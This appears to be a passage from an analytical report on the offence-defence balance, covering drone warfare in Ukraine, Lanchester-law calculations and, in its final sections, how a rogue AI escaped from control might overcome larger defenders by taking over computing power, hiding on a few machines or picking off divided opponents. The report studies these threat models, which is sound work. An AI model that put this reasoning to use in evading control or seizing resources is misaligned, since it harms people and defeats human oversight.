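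Claims about drones' share of all casualties need similar care. CSIS cites estimates that drones cause over 90% of Russian losses. The analyst Rob Lee, asked about a figure of 70% on the policy podcast ChinaTalk, said people should question such statistics when they lack a clear source. Even an accurate share would not show how much drones help the defence, since a man hit by a drone might otherwise have been hit by a shell.

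### Drones on the attack

Attackers have drones too. Ukraine's General Staff counted 8,836 Russian attack drones on 2 December 2026, according to UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026). Russian headquarters use the small infantry groups partly to make defenders reveal themselves, and then hit the positions with drones, artillery and glide bombs. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian drone operators and cuts supply routes, and Dubrovskyi said about a third of it was at Dobropillia. A defender in a trench is easier to find again than a soldier on the move, and his food and replacements have to cross the same dangerous ground.

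The best evidence that drones can restore movement to the battlefield is Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian attack near Lyman, in northern Donetsk region, in September and October 2026. Ukraine first spent weeks striking Russian supply lines with medium-range drones. When the main attack started, other drones hit Russian drone pilots, and infantry and armoured vehicles followed. Meduza puts the advance at 12 to 15 kilometres. Andriy Biletskiy, who commanded the Ukrainian corps, claimed that the operation took about 280 square kilometres and caused 8,000 Russian casualties.

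George Barros, an ISW analyst, concluded that heavy vehicles can still move on the battlefield if the attacker first creates the right conditions. He cautioned that the corps involved was one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources. These accounts don't include a force ratio, so we can't tell from Vivaldi how many troops such an attack needs. Russia had less success with vehicles. In November it made more mechanised assaults around Dobropillia and Kostiantynivka, using autumn weather to hide them, but ISW found that these brought no larger gains.

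Barros also attributes Russia's poor year to the medium-range strikes, which left its front-line troops short of ammunition and made it hard to bring up more men. A defender can use such strikes to stop an attack from forming. An attacker can also use them to delay the defender's reserves, which in Davis's model lowers the force ratio the attacker needs. The advantage then goes to the side with the better drones, whether or not it is defending.

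### Continuity or a new advantage

In *Back in the Trenches* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Biddle argued that the war was an evolution of patterns more than a century old. Tank loss rates were similar to those in the world wars, and some offensives had succeeded while others failed with much the same weapons. He attributed the difference to how each side fought. Troops who dispersed, took cover and defended in depth were hard to dislodge, as they had been since armies adopted the modern system in 1918, while a shallow or thinly manned line still broke. In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* (2024), he explained Ukraine's failure in the south mainly by the depth of the Russian defence.

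The first three years fit this well. The advance on Kyiv failed because the attacking forces were exposed, and the Kharkiv and Kursk offensives succeeded against thinly held lines. The southern offensive stalled when both armies had far fewer first-person-view drones than in 2025. Slow advances also long predate drones, and CSIS itself compares the pace of the recent offensives to that of the Somme in 1916.

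Other analysts see a larger change. Jones and McCabe conclude that the war "heavily favors the defender" and that minefields, fortifications, shelling and drones make it extremely dangerous to mass enough men and armour for a breakthrough. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2025, calls drone swarms a tactical revolution, though she expects counter-drone measures to limit how long their dominance lasts. Michael Horowitz, who tested Biddle's theory with Grauer in 2012, says on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Autonomous Ukraine* that millions of cheap drones are transforming how countries fight. He is describing a return to mass in weapons, which need not favour the defence.

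They disagree partly about what would count as a new pattern. Biddle would expect a deep, well-run defence to stop most attacks in any decade, so slow advances in Donetsk fit both readings. The change between 2025 and 2026 is better evidence. Ukraine's defences were already deep in 2025, yet Russian gains fell by more than nine tenths after Ukraine expanded its medium-range strikes. That suggests drones have an effect of their own. However, SpaceX also restricted Russia's access to its Starlink satellite service in early 2026, and worse Russian infantry may explain part of the fall.

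Biddle acknowledged that a weapon no cover can defeat would undermine his theory. Drones have also moved some way towards being that weapon, because dispersing protects soldiers much better from a shell burst than from a drone that chases one of them. But men on foot still got through often enough to take Pokrovsk after nearly two years, and the Russians still waited for bad weather before sending vehicles forward.

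## How outnumbered a rogue attacker could afford to be

A rogue attacker is a single actor that attacks while most other actors oppose it. It could be a conquering state, an armed group or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. It starts out heavily outnumbered, and the three-to-one rule seems to make its position hopeless. If every defender offsets three attackers, an actor that takes on the whole world needs three times the strength of everyone else combined, which nobody has.

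Testing it requires a measure of the defender's advantage that covers a whole war. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) proposes two. One is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The other is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest, which has the same form as a force ratio. Van Evera defines offence as taking and holding territory, and he thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending. His offence-defence balance includes geography, doctrine, social structure and alliances as well as weapons, so a weakly fortified state with loyal allies can still be hard to conquer.

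Suppose that strength stands in for resources and that the given chance is about even. An attacker with a force ratio of F holds F ÷ (1 + F) of the world's total strength, so the ratios from earlier sections translate into shares:

| Assumption | Force ratio needed | Share of the world's strength |
|---|---|---|
| The local 3:1 rule applies to the whole world | 3 | 75% |
| Davis's theatre ratio, with the attacker massing on a few sectors | 1.5 | 60% |
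| Davis's case with no local advantage for the defender | 0.84 | 46% |

Even in the most favourable case, the attacker needs nearly half of all the strength in the world just to break even. However, all three figures assume that the defenders fight as one army. Davis's defender commands the whole front and sends his reserves wherever the attack falls, but the rest of the world has many governments, which may not help one another in time.

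### Taking the defenders one at a time

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), Lanchester calculated how much an attacker gains from fighting a divided enemy. With equal weapons, an army of 50,000 is evenly matched against an army of 40,000 followed by one of 30,000, because under the square law 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join first, their 70,000 men have nearly twice the fighting strength of the 50,000, in the ratio 49 to 25.

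His example extends to any number of enemies and to defenders with an advantage, though the extension is this report's own arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose D defenders hold n equal positions, too far apart to help one another, and the break-even force ratio at each is three attackers per defender. Under the square law, each defender then kills nine times as fast as each attacker.

1. Each position holds D/n men, and destroying it reduces the square of the attacker's numbers by 9(D/n)².
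2. Destroying all n positions reduces the square by 9D²/n.
3. An attacker with just enough men to take the last position therefore starts with A² = 9D²/n, which gives a force ratio of A/D = 3/√n.

Suppose 100,000 defenders hold 36 positions of about 2,800 men each. An attacker with 50,000 men outnumbers the first garrison 18 to 1 and loses only about 700 men. He loses half his army on the first 27 positions and the other half on the last nine.

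Under the linear law, the attacker gains nothing by attacking the positions one at a time. He needs 300,000 men whether the defenders hold one position or a thousand. RAND's compromise between the two laws uses an exponent of 1.6, and the same steps give a required ratio of attackers to defenders of 3 ÷ n^0.375 for n positions.

| Separate positions | Force ratio needed, square law | RAND's compromise | Linear law |
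|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 3 |

Whether a heavily outnumbered attacker could win this way depends on which law holds, and tests on real battles did not settle the question. The historical averages are less favorable to him than either law. In Helmbold's relation, the attacker loses more men per defender killed as his numerical advantage grows, so an attacker who takes nine positions in turn needs three times as many men as all the defenders combined. The selection effect distorts this relation, so it is weak evidence, but unlike the figure of 0.5, it comes from real battles.

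Better weapons or troops also reduce the number an attacker needs. If his kill rate is four times higher, the requirement halves to 1.5/√n under the square law and falls to a quarter, 0.75, under the linear law. Lanchester explained the smaller gain under the square law with the example of a machine-gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen. It takes 250 such gunners to match 1,000 riflemen, rather than 63, because the riflemen concentrate their fire on a quarter as many targets.

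If the attacker's kill rate is q times higher, the force ratio he needs is 3/√(nq) under the square law and 3/q under the linear law. Consider an actor with 1% of the world's strength, outnumbered 99 to 1:

- Under the square law, n times q must reach about 88,000. He could manage this with 900 isolated positions and a kill rate about 100 times higher, or by fighting everyone at once with a kill rate 88,000 times higher.
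- Under the linear law, a kill rate about 300 times higher is enough, however the defenders arrange themselves.

The square law therefore favours a small attacker who can pick off his enemies one by one, while the linear law favours one with far superior weapons. A small attacker with neither advantage loses under both.

### Defenders who do not wait their turn

The figure of 3/√n assumes that 35 garrisons stay where they are while the attacker destroys the others. Liang and Zhong note that Lanchester's equations describe two isolated forces that receive no reinforcements.

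An attacker could prevent the defenders from reacting by striking everywhere at once, but he then loses his advantage. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švigler, 2026) studies battles on separate fields where neither side can move troops once the fighting starts. Each field has a threshold, the smallest force that wipes out the enemy there, and to win on every field an attacker needs the sum of the thresholds. For equal positions with a local ratio of 3, the sum is three times the defenders' total under either law. An attacker with 50,000 men would have enough for only six of the 36 positions, at about 8,300 men each, and would have nobody left afterwards.

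Slavík and Švigler also prove that, under the square law, the plan that kills the most defenders sends each field either nobody or exactly its threshold, with at most one exception. This plan may fail to win a field the attacker could have won, because fighting a larger garrison elsewhere would kill more defenders. An attacker who wants as many victories as possible should start with the lowest thresholds. That plan suits a conqueror badly, because it leaves the strongest defenders intact and alert.

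The alternative is to attack in turn and hope that the rest do not combine. If m of the n positions have fallen when the remaining defenders join into one force, the square of the force ratio needed is 9 × [m/n² + (1 − m/n)²]. For 36 positions:

| Positions fallen when the others join | Force ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 0.87 |
| Never | 0.5 |

These figures are for a combined force that keeps its positional advantage. If the survivors instead leave their defences after 18 positions have fallen and fight in the open at equal kill rates, the attacker needs a force ratio of only 0.61, not much more than if they had stayed put. Joining up helps most when the defenders have a prepared position to go to. They also have to notice the attack and agree on who the enemy is, which takes longer when the attacker works in secret.

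Qin Shi Huang came close to the attacker's ideal when he conquered all of China in nine years, ending the Warring States period. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe credit his success to better military organisation and siege technology. But he also had six main rivals, and if an attacker's six opponents are equal and isolated, the force ratio needed falls from 3 to 1.2. His rivals' disunity may therefore have helped him as much as his siege engines, though we can't separate the two effects from a single case.

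The same paper lists wars that leaders expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition, including the Japanese invasion of Korea in 1592, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950. In both Korean wars, a great power came to the defender's aid. Bressler and colleagues can't estimate how often that happens, because their formal model contains only two states.

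A long war hurts the outnumbered side in other ways. An attacker who starts with exactly the minimum ratio of 3/√n has no army left when he wins, and under Van Evera's measure he must hold what he takes. In the example with 36 positions, leaving 500 men at each one raises the force he needs from 50,000 to about 62,000. Defenders who are still waiting can also recruit and build. If instead each surviving garrison grows by 2% every time another one falls, he needs about 74,000. But he may be able to use what he captures. Van Evera argues that where conquest is easy, states can turn small conquests into larger ones.

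A surprise first strike could shorten the war. Van Evera points out that using one to reverse a force ratio from 2:1 to 1:2 means little if attackers need 3:1 and "everything" if they need 1.5:1. An attacker with half the defenders' strength, facing them all in one battle, would have to destroy five sixths of their forces by surprise if the break-even ratio is 3:1, or two thirds if it is 1.5:1.

Lawrence's full set of battle records has only 11 attacks at force ratios below 0.5, and most of its battles were between armies with broadly similar weapons. It provides no evidence on how an attacker would fare if it were outnumbered a hundred to one, or if its abilities differed from the defender's as much as an AI system's might.

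### Why the total on each side matters

So far the required force ratio has not depended on how large the two sides are. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that it should. They asked what happens when both sides double their investment. Most writers on offence and defence had skipped this question by treating the balance as a fixed number.

In their model of an invasion, a defender spreads his force evenly over N points because he does not know where the attack will come. The attacker masses on as many points as he can, up to a maximum density, M. At each point he loses B men for each defender, and the rest break through. Their illustration has ten points, a B of 2 and an M of one unit of force:

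| Attacker's force | Defender's force | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point. Only one unit can attack each point, and it is used up in the fight, so no attacker can break through, however large his reserves are. When both forces are small, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defense, but as they grow, the defender can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

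The last two rows show that an attacker with half the defender's strength can break through a thin line. Breaking in at one point takes far fewer troops than conquering every position. If the defenders are split equally among 36 isolated positions and the attacker needs a local ratio of three to one, he can take one position with 3/36, or about 8%, of the defenders' total strength. Taking all of them in turn requires 50% under the square law, and taking them all at once requires 300%.

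The model assumes that every point is alike and that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, which favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds when such assumptions are relaxed. They expect other kinds of attack to behave differently. A ship's defensive missiles would interfere with one another long before they filled the sky, so adding missiles on both sides should keep helping the attacker. They think saturation is plausible but far from certain with drone swarms.

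They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a system has ten undiscovered vulnerabilities, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only those the defender has not found and fixed. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5 usable ones, and if each finds all ten, he has none. If he finds two and the defender finds five, he can expect one. Easy automated searching would therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later, as long as defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

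*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), by contrast, models a cyber arms race in which an attacker can also degrade the AI tools a defender has deployed. The more tools the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains from degrading them, so an initial defensive advantage can shrink as the defender spends more. The paper's measure of advantage compares only the effects of each side's next unit of spending. The outcome of the race also depends on costs and on how each side responds.

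### What would count as numbers for an AI system

AI systems are harder to count than soldiers, because a program can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect extra copies to be cheap and get cheaper as computing costs fall. Hardware is a better unit to count. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that, if capable systems continue to need a lot of computing, the number of available devices could determine the number, speed or capability of the agents on each side.

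An AI system with a fixed amount of computing power could run many slow copies or a few fast ones. If each copy's kill rate were proportional to its speed, running twice as many copies at half the speed would double the system's fighting strength under the square law (½ × 2² = 2) and leave it unchanged under the linear law. That proportionality is doubtful, because a task may be too hard for any number of slow or weak copies.

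Losses work differently too. Deleting a copy achieves little if the attacker can start another on the same machine, so the defender has to find and seize the hardware. Stealing computing power also changes the force ratio faster than destroying it, because theft weakens one side and strengthens the other. A rogue system with 1% of the world's computing power that took over a fifth of everyone else's would raise its force ratio from 0.01 to 0.26. To reach Davis's 1.5, it would have to take over about 60%.

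Lanchester's equations fit this kind of conflict poorly, because a failed cyberattack may cost the attacker almost nothing. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for the case in which attempts matter more than losses. If a target has n layers of defence, each fails with probability p, and an attacker makes N attempts, the chance of at least one success is

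L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If a defense has 10 layers that each fail half the time, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 62% chance of success. With 20 layers, that chance falls to about 0.1%, and the attacker needs roughly a million attempts to reach 62%. Adding layers therefore helps the defender a lot, as long as they fail independently. A single flaw that defeats several of them at once would remove most of the benefit.

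Greater numbers can also be a weakness. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that many of the most damaging attacks need no more than a laptop, and that every extra device a defender runs is another one to protect. Numbers can hurt the attacker too, because launching many attacks from one device makes them easy to spot and block. To take and hold territory, a rogue system would still need robots or people willing to act for it, and the ratios in the earlier sections would apply more directly to them.

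### Whether the defenders would be on the same side

The most direct version of the argument about numbers in AI is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed in a blog post. If researchers can align AI systems, meaning make them pursue the goals their makers intend, then aligned systems can fight for control as hard as a rogue one and copy any strategy it uses. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a 2026 post from AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, explains that the contest would then be "just a numbers game". If so, a rogue with 1% of the computing power should lose.

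According to the post, the defenders probably would not fight on those terms. It describes an exercise in Washington in which the players discovered a rogue AI and shut down AI systems internationally. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers and the players had switched off every system that might have competed with it. They concluded that it would probably outmanoeuvre them. The exercise shows only what informed people expected, not what would happen.

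The post also suggests that defenders might lose to a rogue without such limits if they use only AI systems that follow simple instructions predictably. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that companies and governments that own defensive systems have to obey the law, so the "good AI" that the researcher Yann LeCun expects to stop a bad one might not have permission to do it. If such restraints made the defenders' systems a hundred times less effective, the force ratio a rogue needs against all of them together would fall from 3 to 0.3 under the square law and to 0.03 under the linear law.

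Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, drew a more hopeful conclusion in his reply to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with one ending in which AI systems kill most people. He considered biological weapons, hacking and persuasion and judged that a takeover by these means was "far from a slam dunk", according to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The main objection in that discussion is that the best AI systems in the scenario are all allied with one another, and the defensive technology would have to come from them, so they could fail to produce it.

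This objection shows only that the attacker might not be outnumbered. If most of the world's AI systems share a flaw because they are copies of a few models, they could all turn on their users together, and counting them as defenders would be a mistake. The argument from numbers is strongest against a single system that goes wrong while the others keep working, and it depends on those others being capable and free to act. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly called for powerful aligned AI to protect against rogue agents in real time, and added that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness.

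Other writers question whether a contest of strength would take place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that two sides that can destroy each other have a reason to negotiate, unless one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might not work on a system that does not weigh threats as governments do. It recommends monitoring, and dedicated teams with resources in place before an AI escapes human control. In the example of the 36 positions, such teams would shorten the time the defenders need to combine, and that time affects the result more than any plausible change in their numbers.

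An attacker who only wants to destroy does not need to hold ground, so the ratios for conquest do not apply. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is that it would empower its users and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not a system ever goes rogue. Nick Bostrom had made the general point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which imagines a history in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon from common materials and asks how civilisation would have survived. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Everyone else would outnumber them about a million to one, but that would help only if every attempt could be stopped.
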